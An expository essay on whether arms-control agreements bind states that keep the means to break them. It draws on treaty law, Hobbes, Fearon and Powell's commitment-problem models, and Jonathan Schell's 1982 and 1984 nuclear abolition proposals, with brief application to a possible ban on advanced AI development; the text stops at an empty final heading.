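# Do agreements on dangerous technology bind parties that could still overturn them by force?

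## What it means for an agreement to bind a party that can break it

Arms control agreements forbid or limit weapons that would benefit a state most if no other state had them. Governments have made such agreements about nuclear weapons, missiles and chemical weapons, and some researchers and campaigners now want one that halts or pauses the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose two rival states sign a ban of this kind. Each keeps the experts who understand the technology, the factories that could produce it, and an army. Either could break the ban next year, and whichever did so could defeat any response by the other. Does the ban bind them, and if not, what would they have to give up before it did?

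The American writer Jonathan Schell gave two answers to this question for nuclear weapons. In 1982 he called for disarmament and an end to national sovereignty. In 1984 he proposed an agreement that sovereign states would protect by keeping the ability to rebuild their weapons. These answers seem directly opposed, partly because the phrases "binding" and "giving up the means to break it" are imprecise.

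### Three senses of "binding"

"Binding" has a settled meaning in law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for treaties between states, and its central rule, Article 26, begins "Every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it" (see the commentary by Salmon, 2011, in *1969 Vienna Convention*). In this sense, a ban binds a nuclear-armed state as firmly as it binds Luxembourg. A state can contest a treaty's validity on grounds such as error, fraud or coercion, but not on the ground that a party could get away with breaking it.

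A treaty can be legally binding and still allow a party to leave. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party may withdraw under the treaty's own withdrawal clause or with the consent of all the parties. Without such a clause or consent, it may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, an innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as a secret weapons programme can fairly be said to do under a disarmament treaty. A state can therefore sometimes leave a ban legally and then build what the ban prohibited. How much twelve months' notice helps the other parties depends on how long the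 technology takes to build.

Historians who ask whether a treaty was binding usually mean whether the parties complied, which is easier to observe than why they complied. But a state can comply without being bound by the treaty. It may keep to the terms for twenty years because it never wanted the weapon, in which case its record is little evidence of what it would do if it came to want one.

The most important sense for dangerous technology concerns incentives. An agreement binds in this sense if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even when breaking it looks most attractive. Political scientists call such an agreement self-enforcing. An agreement can easily bind in some of the three senses but not others. For example, a treaty can be in force while one party cheats in secret, and honest leaders can keep a treaty that their successors will have strong incentives to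 break.

### Four things a party might give up

"The means to break the agreement" is just as slippery. A party to a ban could give up any of these:

- the banned capability, which is the weapon, system or activity that the agreement forbids or limits;
- its rebuilding capacity, meaning the knowledge, materials, factories or computing power with which it could restore the banned capability;
- its other armed force, which the agreement does not cover but which the party could use to resist or overturn it;
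- its sovereign right to go to war or to withdraw from the agreement.

Every ban requires parties to give up the banned technology itself. A state that scraps its warheads but keeps the physicists and reactors to build more, its conventional forces, and its freedom to leave the agreement has given up only that. The claim that parties must also "give up the means to break the agreement by force" could refer to any of the other three, and much of the dispute depends on which one is meant. If one person thinks bans can work without this and has armies in mind, and another thinks they can't and has factories in mind, the two may not disagree.

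The items also differ in whether a state can physically give them up. Engineers can cut up a missile while inspectors watch, but they can't remove what a physicist knows. A state that keeps its army can give up the right to withdraw only by promising not to withdraw, and if its promise not to build needed backing, so does this one.

### Hobbes on covenants

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes makes the classic argument that promises need force behind them: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He argues that words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger, so a person who performs his half of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will perform the second half. Where no common power stands over both parties, he holds that any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant of mutual trust. Pride in keeping one's word could in principle hold people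 to their promises as fear does, but he thinks it too rare to rely on. His remedy is for everyone to hand their power to one man or one assembly, strong enough to make each keep faith with the rest. For states, the equivalent would be something like a world government.

In his discussion of alliances, Hobbes calls leagues between commonwealths lawful and "profitable for the time they last", even though no power stands above them. He says they stay valid until a just cause of distrust arises. That cause has to be something that happened after the promise, because what didn't stop a man from promising shouldn't excuse him from performing. On this view, a state that signed a ban knowing that its rival kept factories and an army couldn't cite either as its reason for quitting. It would need a new fact, such as a factory starting up again.

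Hobbes also argues that a promise not to defend oneself against force by force is always void, since nobody can be understood to give up the right to resist death. He has individuals in mind, but the argument extends naturally to states, and it suggests that no treaty can be relied on to keep a party passive once that party fears for its survival. Yet he holds that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it until some new and just cause of fear appears. Modern law differs on this point, since the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* voids any treaty that one side obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

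Hobbes therefore makes a weaker claim about states than his line about the sword suggests. Agreements among armed equals are fragile but can still be worth having.

### Why two well-informed states can fail to make a deal

Hobbes explains why a promise may fail, but he says less about why rulers who foresee this don't find some other bargain, given how much a war would hurt them both. Fearon (1995) starts from that puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose the thing in dispute is worth 1, and each of two states has an even chance of winning a war that would do each of them 0.1 in damage. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. Such splits exist even without a world government, so Fearon thinks that scholars who point to international anarchy haven't explained war until they say what stops the two states from settling.

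He finds two convincing answers. One is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a promise that both sides want now fails because both know that one side will later gain by breaking it.

In Fearon's simplest case, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight it out. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation in problems like this because each side can punish cheating later, but they don't here because the victim may be dead and unable to retaliate.

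States are in the same position when striking first brings a large enough advantage. If the state that attacks first now wins with probability 0.7, each expects 0.6 from a surprise attack and needs at least 0.6 of the prize to stay at peace. No division of the prize can give both that much. Both would still prefer an even split to a war entered on equal terms (0.5 against 0.4), but the split won't hold because each would gain more by attacking first. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually narrow the range of workable bargains and seldom eliminate it. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning that war was therefore inevitable, and they had until then been at peace with the same military technology.

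The version of the problem that bears most directly on technology arises from a coming shift in power and doesn't require a surprise attack. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) considers two states that divide a stream of benefits over time, with no secrets between them. One is weak today and will be strong tomorrow. To keep its rival from attacking now, the weak state has to offer at least as much as the rival could win by fighting, and much of that has to come from future years. But once the weak state is strong, it won't accept less than it could win by fighting then, so it can credibly promise only what remains. If that is too little, the rival attacks while it is still stronger.

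Suppose that war would destroy a tenth of all benefits from then on, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30 to 70 per cent. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of each year's benefits. If it waits, its rival will be able to secure that same 0.63, leaving the declining state at most 0.37. An offer of all the first year's benefits makes up the difference only if the declining state values next year's benefits at less than about 59 per cent of this year's. Powell's general condition is that a deal fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In this example, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points is enough to make a deal fail if the states are very patient.

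Better intelligence wouldn't help these two states, because they already agree about who will be strong and when. Neither has to be aggressive for the problem to arise. In Fearon's account of his own version of the model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown more than it fears a future attack.

Both models treat each state as a single decision-maker, and neither yields an estimate of how often real states go to war for this reason. In Fearon's reading, fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war in 1914 but probably didn't cause the war by itself. The models do bear on what parties should give up, though. A rising state can have a selfish reason to limit its own new strength, since doing so may spare it an attack. Powell reports that bargaining need not break down when each concession changes the military odds only slightly,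 even though the concessions add up. It can break down when the odds jump suddenly, as when one side gains a strategic mountain pass. By the same reasoning, a ban is in more danger from one large, quick gain than from slow gains that add up to the same amount.

Some people expect AI to bring such a gain. Developers build an advanced AI system by training it, which means adjusting it using enormous amounts of data. Training requires compute, a term for both the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they perform. A ban might forbid large training runs, and compute would then be part of each party's rebuilding capacity. The feared end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Powell's argument to a state that reaches very powerful AI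 first and might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. They think it is far from clear that such a lead is possible, partly because its holder would have to blunt any retaliatory attack, but rivals who believed it was possible might still act.

### When keeping a ban pays

A simple game makes the third sense of "binding" exact. Two states agree not to build a technology. If both comply, each gets 3. If both race to build it, each gets 1. If one builds in secret while the other complies, the cheat gets 5 and the complier gets 0. These payoffs are totals over the whole life of the agreement. Both states prefer the ban to the race, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. If the other complies, cheating gets it 5 instead of 3, and if the other cheats, cheating gets it 1 instead of 0. Greed and fear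 are therefore both reasons to cheat, which makes the ban as it stands a commitment problem.

Now add verification (the declarations, inspections and technical checks by which parties establish whether others comply) and enforcement (what they do to a violator afterwards). Suppose that cheating comes to light with probability *p*, and that the other state then starts building as well, soon enough to restore the race. The cheat ends up with 1 if inspectors catch it and 5 if they don't, an average of 5 − 4*p*. A state that complies while its rival complies gets 3. So complying is at least as good as cheating when

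3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, or *p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Inspectors who would catch a cheat half the time are enough to bind both states, even though both keep their factories, their armies and their right to leave. If successful cheating were worth 9 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch a cheat 75% of the time. False alarms also raise the threshold. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state one time in ten, and each false accusation restarts the race, the original threshold rises from 50% to 55%.

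All of this depends on the other state responding soon enough. A breakout is an open or secret rush to acquire the banned capability before others can respond, and the response window is the time from its start until a response can no longer undo its advantage. If the response comes after the window has closed, a cheat keeps its 5 even if it is caught. Since 5 is more than 3, no value of *p* is high enough to deter cheating, even 1. A response may also undo only part of the advantage. One that cuts the cheat's total to 2 works if *p* is at least two thirds, and one that leaves it with more than 3 never works. If the window shrinks as technology improves, as it might during a pause in AI development, a ban that was worth keeping when the parties signed it can stop being so without either of them doing anything wrong.

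Capacity therefore affects how much a response can still undo, and it can help both the violator and the victim. Suppose inspectors need three months to notice a violation. If building the weapon takes two years, the other side has 21 months to protest, impose sanctions or build its own. If the factories stand ready and the job takes one month, the inspectors notice two months after the weapon is finished. That is the argument for tearing the factories down. But the victim would also need its factories to catch up, just as it would need its army to threaten the violator. If both sides scrap their plants but one of them hides a single plant, the honest side has to rebuild before it can start catching up.

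## Schell in 1982: disarmament and the end of sovereignty

In the simple game, a ban could bind two states that both kept their armies. Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, denied that nuclear disarmament could last if states kept their armies. The book consists of three essays that first ran in *The New Yorker*. The first describes what a full-scale nuclear war would do, and the second considers what human extinction would mean. The third, "The Choice", is about how to avoid extinction and contains the argument about sovereignty, most of which concerns war, not treaties.

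### How nuclear weapons ruined war

Schell defines a sovereign state as one with the right and the power to go to war for its interests, so the connection between sovereignty and war is almost true by definition. By "war" he means only war between states, and he says he won't discuss revolutionary war. This restriction becomes a problem later in his argument, because under a single world authority every war would be roughly of the kind he excludes.

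States used war to settle disputes that nothing else could settle. Schell draws here on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who compared the decision by arms to cash payment in a business that runs mostly on credit. States seldom fight to the very end, and often stop once they can see who would win. But the terms on which they stop depend on which side would run out of strength if they fought on. War could therefore settle a dispute for good only because it left the loser unable to contest the result, an outcome Schell calls the disarmament of one side by the other.

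With nuclear weapons, the losing side in a war is no longer helpless. Two countries with large arsenals would both be destroyed before either ran out of missiles, so neither could win. Schell extends this argument to conventional war between nuclear powers. If one of them lost on the ground with its missiles untouched and accepted defeat, force would not have decided the matter, because the loser would have chosen not to use weapons that could still reverse the result. He doubts that any power would make that choice. He notes that the United States had reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in Europe if it faced a conventional defeat there.

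Schell does not call war obsolete, although Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* summarised his book in 1982 as arguing that nuclear weapons had made it so. He says things become obsolete when something better replaces them, as engines replaced horses, and nothing has replaced war. The nuclear powers now threaten annihilation in disputes they would once have fought over. In January 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter said the United States would use any means necessary to repel an outside attempt to control the Persian Gulf. Schell reads this as a threat of nuclear war over oil. He concludes that states keep nuclear weapons to protect their sovereignty as well as to prevent nuclear war, since they could quickly dismantle the weapons if prevention were their only aim.

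Schell's evidence that no nuclear power would accept a defeat is weak. He writes that no two nuclear powers had fought even a conventional war in thirty-six years, but he omits the 1969 border clashes between Soviet and Chinese troops. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, they fought in the mountains of Kargil, and Pakistan's forces gave up the heights they had seized. Schell sets Vietnam aside as a war against a non-nuclear opponent. Yet the United States lost there with its nuclear arsenal intact, presumably because using it would have been worse than losing the war. These cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that a verdict may not hold when the loser still has decisive weapons and has also lost something it can't bear to lose.

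### From nuclear disarmament to the end of sovereignty

Towards the end of the essay, Schell sets two aims: to eliminate nuclear weapons, and to create a political means of making the decisions that states used to make through war. He thinks that if states disarm without a new way to settle disputes, every clash will tempt them to rearm. If they create one but keep some arms, its decisions "will not be binding, for they will be subject to challenge by force".

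He then argues that scrapping nuclear weapons alone isn't enough. A state that defends itself with arms of any kind is still fully sovereign, and so still free to build nuclear weapons. If it were losing a conventional war, it would have a strong reason to build them, because even threatening to use them might drive the invader back. So nuclear disarmament requires conventional disarmament. The nuclear powers won't give up their armies while other countries keep theirs, so every country must disarm. A country with no arms has lost the power to go to war, which is what made it sovereign. Schell concludes that people must "lay down our arms, relinquish sovereignty, and found a political system" that can settle disputes peacefully.

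The point about legal freedom adds little, since many states have been free to build nuclear weapons and never wanted them. The losing state's motive matters more, but how much it matters depends on how fast that state can build a bomb. If its army collapses in six weeks and a bomb takes eighteen months, the bomb comes too late unless work began before the war. If the war lasts for years, Schell's fear is reasonable. He doesn't estimate how long the war would last or how long a bomb would take to build.

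Schell in 1982 asks for three of the four things a party might give up: the banned weapons, other armed force and the sovereign right to go to war. He doesn't ask parties to give up all capacity to rebuild the weapons, because he thinks humanity can never lose the scientific knowledge. "The Choice" doesn't discuss reactors or uranium plants. He wants the knowledge itself to deter rearmament. In his view, people who know how to build the weapons, and who really grasp that rearming could end the species, would refuse to rearm.

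Schell says he leaves the design of the new political system to others. He doesn't use the phrase "world government" in the essay, but reviewers, including the sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983), thought he was proposing one. Time's *Second Thoughts on Schell* described it as a government "of unspecified political complexion". Their reading is fair, since a body that makes binding decisions for disarmed nations that are no longer sovereign is a government, whatever it is called. His near-term proposals are much more modest. He wants talks on preventing a war by mistake, and a freeze on further deployment of nuclear weapons or, better still, the halving of the superpowers' arsenals that the American diplomat George Kennan had suggested.

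### Does the argument apply to treaties?

Schell's remark about binding decisions concerns the rulings of a future political system. He doesn't apply it to treaties between states that stay armed, though his reasoning seems to extend to them. If armed states can challenge such a system's rulings by force, they can challenge a treaty the same way, and a ban on a dangerous technology wouldn't bind them until they disarmed.

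The inference is weaker than the original claim for two reasons. A party to a treaty usually signed because it expected to gain, whereas a verdict is imposed on a loser who never wanted it. A ban also covers only one technology, while a world political system would have to settle everything that states have fought over, including borders and survival. This second difference is smaller if the technology is powerful enough to decide those other disputes.

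Even for verdicts, Schell moves too quickly from what a party *could* do to what it *would* do. Suppose a ruling takes away a province that a state values at 10. Its army would have a 60% chance of retaking the province, in a war causing losses the state values at 8. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 8 = −2, so the state accepts the ruling. If it valued the province at 20, fighting would be worth 0.6 × 20 − 8 = 4, and it would fight. The state has the same army and the same right to use it in both cases, but the ruling binds it, in the third sense of "binding", only in the first.

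Schell could reply that his system has to last forever, and that sooner or later it would rule against a powerful state on something the state would rather fight for. If the chance of such a ruling is 1% a year, the cumulative chance is about 40% over fifty years and 63% over a century. Schell reasons similarly about nuclear war, writing that a holocaust *will* occur unless the arsenals go. This is a good reply for a permanent system, but it has less force against a ban that only needs to hold for twenty years, over which the cumulative chance is 18%.

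There is also a tension in the text. If violence between nuclear powers can no longer achieve anything, as Schell says, then a nuclear-armed state can't profitably overturn a treaty by force either. But it could still ignore the treaty, and if inspectors caught it cheating, no other state could safely make it stop. I think this is the strongest form of Schell's point as it applies to agreements, although he doesn't put it this way. The other parties could still respond without going to war, such as by imposing sanctions or restarting their own programmes, and in the simple game restarting was enough.

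Two of Schell's defenders supplied evidence that states can observe a ban while keeping their armies and the banned weapon. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Aron Bernstein and Jeanne Theis Whitaker discussed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of poison gas. They wrote that the major signatories stockpiled gas and trained their troops to use it, but did not use it in combat even in the Second World War. Their explanation is that the stockpiles deterred its use. Japan did use gas in China, but that exception fits their explanation because China couldn't retaliate with gas.

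### Where the force would go

*Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) gives the name "Nuclear World Government Argument" to the claim that Hobbes's case for a sovereign over individuals now applies to states. Hobbes thought states needed a common power less than individuals did, because a ruler's constant readiness for war still left his subjects able to work and trade. Nuclear weapons undermine that reasoning. Schell makes the same comparison. People who leave the state of nature, he says, surrender their capacity for violence to a central authority, which uses it under law. The nuclear powers, by contrast, have in effect combined their weapons into one machine that can kill everybody, and each of them can still set it off.

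In that comparison, the authority takes over the capacity for violence. But Schell also wants decisions to be both made and guaranteed without violence, and he doesn't explain what would happen if a region refused to obey. If the authority has forces, whoever commands them can overturn any agreement, and nobody else has the means to resist. If it has none, compliance depends on a shared fear of extinction, and it is unclear why that fear would restrain disarmed peoples when it can't be trusted to restrain armed states. Part of the answer is that a disarmed people would have to rearm first, which would give others time to notice, although those others would be disarmed too.

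Wrong made a version of this objection at the time. He wrote that ethnic and ideological differences wouldn't vanish along with sovereign states, and that local groups might rearm in secret, even with nuclear weapons. He suspected that controlling them might take a world police force "of totalitarian reach and proportions". Schell offers only one sentence against this danger, suggesting that the popular movement behind the new institutions might later act as a check on them. He doesn't say how an unarmed public would check an armed police force. The conflicts that worried Wrong also resemble the revolutionary wars that Schell had declined to discuss.

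Secession raises the same difficulty. *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?* (Pavković 2015) discusses it in a comment on the political theorist Luis Cabrera, who counts it among the main problems facing a world state built to remove the nuclear threat. By Schell's reasoning, a region that seceded with its physicists would again be a sovereign state free to build bombs. To keep the region, the world state might have to fight the kind of war it was founded to end.

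Scholars who share Schell's fear of nuclear war disagree about the remedy. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts two radical positions. The "Weberian" school, named after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force, holds that only an authoritative world state would be enough. Daniel Deudney instead proposes an order of mutual restraint, with an internal balance of power and strong arms control institutions. In an interview with E-International Relations, Craig calls world government the logical answer, however utopian, and says that those who reject it should admit they can accept eventual extermination. But Deudney prefers divided power even though he also thinks that a large nuclear war might cause human extinction (Deudney 2024).

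Divided power is a better answer to Wrong's worry about a world police force, because nobody commands all of it. But a party strong enough to check the centre is probably strong enough to defy it, and Schell says decisions don't bind when a party can do that.

### Who disarms first

Schell recognises that a nation which disarms alone puts its interests, and eventually its independence, at the mercy of armed rivals. The rivals might not take advantage. He notes that the United States didn't exploit its nuclear monopoly right after the Second World War. But no nation has chosen to take that risk.

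Schell's order of events is circular. He writes that disarmament becomes "a merely technical matter" once the world has found a political solution, but he also holds that political decisions won't bind anyone until disarmament is complete. Crisis Magazine's *case against world government*, a Cold War essay, explains why neither superpower would go first. No state would give up control of its security unless it was certain that the central authority could deal with its enemies, and a new authority couldn't offer that certainty. The United States, for instance, could never be sure that the Soviet Union had surrendered every weapon.

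The obvious way out is to do both gradually, which is roughly what Schell's first steps do. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Toward Systemic Disarmament*, open their chapter by quoting his call to relinquish sovereignty and then work out a schedule. States would first take an inventory of their arms and prepare sites for dismantling them. The greater powers would then disarm at the same time and in proportion, under intensive monitoring, while an International Peace Force took shape.

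Powell's point about small concessions favours this approach, but each step becomes riskier as the arsenals shrink. Suppose two states have 10,000 warheads each, and one of them hides an extra 20. The hidden warheads hardly matter when both states cut to 5,000, but they give the cheat a nuclear monopoly when both cut their declared arsenals to zero. A gradual plan is therefore fairly safe until near the end, when the original problem returns and either the authority must be able to protect the honest state or that state must be able to rebuild its arsenal in time.

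Lopez-Claros and his colleagues are also inconsistent about where disarmament should stop. In their summary, each country keeps only the arms it needs for internal security, but in the chapter itself, each keeps enough for self-defence. The difference is decisive for Schell, because a state that can defend itself against its neighbours is still sovereign.

### Whether deterrence was already enough

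Some critics thought that nuclear deterrence already did what Schell wanted a new political system to do. The best known was Theodore Draper, who wrote *How Not to Think About Nuclear War* in The New York Review of Books in July 1982. According to Wrong's account in Partisan Review (1983), Draper favoured "minimum deterrence", which would halt or sharply slow the nuclear arms race and put more money into conventional forces, mostly in Europe.

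When readers objected that deterrence depended on arms reductions and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, Draper replied in The New York Review of Books that it needed neither. The superpowers had done without both for decades, he argued, and each had held back because it could not use its weapons without destroying itself. If Draper is right, fully armed states can refrain from the most dangerous act available to them, with no authority above them to enforce restraint, for as long as that act remains suicidal.

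Schell gives two replies. The logical one is that once a first strike has destroyed a country, retaliation serves no purpose, so the threat to retaliate has no good reason behind it. He weakens this argument himself by listing other motives, such as revenge, that might lead a country to retaliate anyway, and by adding that nobody could predict events after the first explosion. Because retaliation remains possible, it can deter an attacker even if it would be pointless.

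His better reply is that deterrence doesn't protect against a faulty computer or a misread signal. The decades without a nuclear war that Draper can cite are too few to show that the system is safe. If deterrence had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would still have had a nearly even chance of lasting the first thirty-six years. Much of their disagreement depends on the yearly risk, which neither man estimated.

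Wrong complained in Partisan Review that Schell concedes that fear has already ended war between the superpowers, then passes lightly over the point. Wrong thought that nuclear weapons had almost certainly prevented a third world war, which would have been fought with conventional arms and been far more destructive than the first two. That is a serious objection to abolishing nuclear weapons while keeping armies. Schell avoids it by proposing to abolish armies as well, which is why he needs the world authority that Wrong feared. Wrong didn't much like deterrence either, and in Partisan Review he called it ancient balance-of-power politics with an almost infinitely greater risk if it fails.

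Other critics attacked the claim about extinction. *Irresponsible Warnings*, a review in Reason, argued that Schell's remedy stems from his conclusion that nuclear war puts the species in mortal danger, and Wrong reported that several of Schell's authorities had explicitly denied that such a war might leave no survivors. If these critics were right, Schell's analysis of war would still hold, since it needs only two countries that can destroy each other, but his case for giving up whatever sovereignty is necessary would fail. Schell argues that people must treat the possibility of extinction as a certainty because extinction allows no second chance. But a world authority might also bring a small chance of permanent disaster, such as a tyranny that nobody outside it could overthrow, and the same rule would then count against his remedy.

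Later admirers have tended to accept Schell's diagnosis but soften his remedy. In Global Governance Forum's *The Fate of the Earth and Jonathan Schell as A Historian* (2022), Lopez-Claros repeats a story told by two eminent Russians at a gathering in Moscow. They said that the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had ordered a translation of Schell's book and circulated one hundred numbered, top-secret copies, and that many senior officials came to see the arms race as futile. The story is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that those officials wanted to dissolve the Soviet state. A 2020 essay in The New Republic describes Schell's programme as abolishing nuclear weapons soon and national sovereignty eventually, and calls it no less realistic than the belief that the status quo can last. That order comes from his 1984 book. In 1982 he had argued that neither abolition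 could last without the other.

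## Schell in 1984: an agreement protected by the ability to rebuild

In *The Abolition*, published in 1984, Schell still wanted the nuclear powers to scrap every nuclear weapon, but he no longer asked them to give up their sovereignty. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he wanted a way to abolish the weapons "that does not require us to found a world government", because he saw almost no interest in founding one.

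### What the plan asks of states

Schell's plan starts from the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers, in which neither could change the political map at the other's expense. He wanted "to freeze the status quo", a phrase quoted in The New York Review of Books, while averting a nuclear holocaust. Wieseltier (1985), in *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, lists the steps in order: a freeze on arsenals at their existing size, an agreement to abolish them, and defences against nuclear attack.

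No world police force would enforce the agreement. Schell expected it to last because each state would know that "a breakdown of the agreement would be to no one's advantage". Every former nuclear power would still have the knowledge and means to make the weapons, so a state that rebuilt its weapons would soon face rivals that had done the same. This is weaponless deterrence, in which the ability to rebuild abolished weapons, rather than possession of them, deters an attack or a violation.

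The 1984 plan takes away only one of the four things a party might give up, the banned weapons. In 1982 Schell had treated the ability of a state losing a war to build a bomb as a reason to abolish armies as well, but the 1984 plan relies on that ability to protect the agreement.

The idea draws on Schell's earlier book. McFarlane (1984), in a review also titled *The Abolition*, recalls Schell's remark that taking warheads off their missiles would move humanity away from annihilation by the time needed to put them back. Dismantling the warheads would add the time needed to rebuild them. In 1982 this was a consolation for the fact that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them, but by 1984 it had become a selling point for governments and military planners, who could rearm if disarmament failed.

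The added time is the plan's clearest advantage over ordinary deterrence. Schell had criticised deterrence for offering no protection against a faulty computer or a misread signal. A false warning of incoming missiles may leave a leader only minutes to decide whether to fire. If the leader has no missiles and needs a month to build a weapon, the same warning can at worst start a month of work, and someone will probably find the error before it is finished.

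Wieseltier thought Schell owed his readers an explanation. In the first book, he wrote, Schell had said that the world needed a new political order and that deterrence was dangerous, and in the second Schell angrily asked who had ever said such things. Schell did give a practical reason for the change, that nobody wanted a world government. But that doesn't answer his own 1982 argument that states which disarm without a new way to settle disputes will be tempted to rearm at every clash.

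The political freeze comes closest to an answer. If no great power tries to change the status quo by force, a world authority has less to decide. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defence to the British government, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books and asked whose status quo it was and who would preserve it. Within seven years of the book's publication, Germany had reunified and the Soviet Union had dissolved. No war between the superpowers followed, so political change on that scale needn't wreck a nuclear stalemate. But a treaty that depended on the status quo of 1984 would have lost most of its basis.

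### A violation, step by step

Suppose that two states have scrapped all their nuclear weapons. Each could build a new one in 30 days, and inspectors would need 10 days to notice that work had begun. One state cheats. Its rival starts work on day 10 and finishes on day 40, while the cheat finishes on day 30. The cheat is the only nuclear power in the world for 10 days. In general:

length of the monopoly = detection time + the rival's building time − the cheat's building time

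If both states build at the same speed, the cheating state's monopoly lasts as long as detection took. If building took two years instead of 30 days, the monopoly would still last 10 days, but the inspectors' warning would come almost two years before the first bomb instead of 20 days before it. That would leave far more time for diplomacy or sanctions.

Fast rebuilding is the better protection against hidden weapons, though slow rebuilding is better against a new programme. A state that secretly kept its last 10 warheads can reveal them without having to build anything, and its rival then needs 30 days to respond at the fast pace or two years at the slow one.

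Schell's readers disagreed about how long he thought rearmament would take. McFarlane wrote of a distance from annihilation of "months, if not years". In an October 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, John Clarke of the Bronx said Schell hoped experts could show that deterrence would stay credible if states could rearm in about a month. Clarke complained that Zuckerman had reduced the book to "agree to agree" and ignored its main argument, that nuclear weapons can deter without existing.

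Zuckerman replied that he had no answer to that argument. The nuclear powers weren't prepared to dismantle their weapons, he wrote, partly because a country that had got rid of everything couldn't rearm in about a month. Their unwillingness was real, but only his point about rearming bears on whether the plan would work if states adopted it.

Whether a state could rebuild within a month depends on what it has to get rid of. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), notes that the United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, but thinks India might now need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. The slowest job is making the fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes. A state that keeps a stock of it, along with trained staff and working tools, might meet Schell's timetable,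 but one that has to start from uranium ore almost certainly couldn't. A one-month capacity therefore looks rather like a disassembled arsenal, and the treaty would have to specify how far apart the parts must be.

Schelling had raised that problem in 1976, when he asked whether India "had" the bomb after its nuclear test two years earlier. He compared the question with asking whether Switzerland has an army. Not really, he answered, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. He thought the useful description of any country's nuclear status was a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date.

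With a 10-day monopoly and one or two bombs, the cheat could threaten a city and demand concessions, but the rival could stall until its own bombs were ready. The cheat would then lose its advantage, as Schell predicted. But if the cheat used those days to destroy its rival's ability to rebuild, the monopoly would not end.

McFarlane objected that Schell relied on shame before international opinion to deter a violator, and that the military build-up of the time showed that the superpowers had no such scruples. He was right about shame, but the ability to rebuild deters without it, since even a state with no conscience would gain nothing from a short and useless monopoly.

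### The race to rearm

Schelling began working on this problem long before Schell did. He published *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* in Foreign Affairs in 1962, and in 2009 he complained that the subject still hadn't received the careful study that strategists had given to nuclear deterrence. A new campaign for abolition had begun in 2007 with a newspaper article by Henry Kissinger and three other American elder statesmen. Schelling wrote that hardly anyone in the campaign explained why a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than a world with some.

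Schelling's main worry is war. No country had a nuclear weapon in 1939, and six years later the United States had invented two kinds and used both. After abolition, governments would begin the next major war with the invention already made. Every responsible government would have to assume that the others would start rebuilding as soon as war looked likely, so it would start too. Schelling suggests that the first to finish could bomb the other side's laboratories and factories while demanding surrender, threaten to bomb them and insist that its own teams be free to find and wreck them, or try to kill the enemy's leaders. He adds that all of this would be in the interest of self-defence.

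He sums up the result as a world of "hair-trigger mobilization plans", in which any war could become a nuclear war and "the urge to preempt would dominate".

Schelling asks here, much as Schell did in 1982, whether a government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons. Schell's 1984 plan lets states keep their armies and their ability to build bombs, so he has to explain why a state losing a long war wouldn't build bombs once its army had failed. The political freeze makes such a war less likely, but it offers no protection once the war has begun.

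A race can start even when both sides would rather keep the ban. Suppose each state gets 3 if both leave their factories idle and 1 if both race. If only one races, it wins but gets only 2.5, because a world with nuclear weapons is dangerous even for the winner, and the state that waited gets 0. Neither has a reason to race if it is sure the other won't. But suppose one of them thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival is about to start. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − *q*), and racing is worth *q* + 2.5(1 − *q*). Racing is better whenever *q* is more than one third.

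So a one-in-three suspicion is enough, and in a crisis each side knows that the other is making the same calculation. In *Arms and Influence*, quoted on the blog Isegoria (2026), Schelling describes something similar in 1914, when railways and army reserves made mobilisation both hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. A state preparing to defend itself looked much like one preparing to attack. The same would be true of a government that reopened its bomb factories as a precaution.

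Schelling does mention two ways out. Former nuclear powers could let it be known that they would promptly match any rearmament, which amounts to weaponless deterrence. Or, if the ban was failing anyway, they could agree to rearm together up to small arsenals, using the inspectors already in place to keep the process even. He offers this second idea very tentatively, but it would at least give frightened governments an alternative to racing.

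### Why small numbers are dangerous

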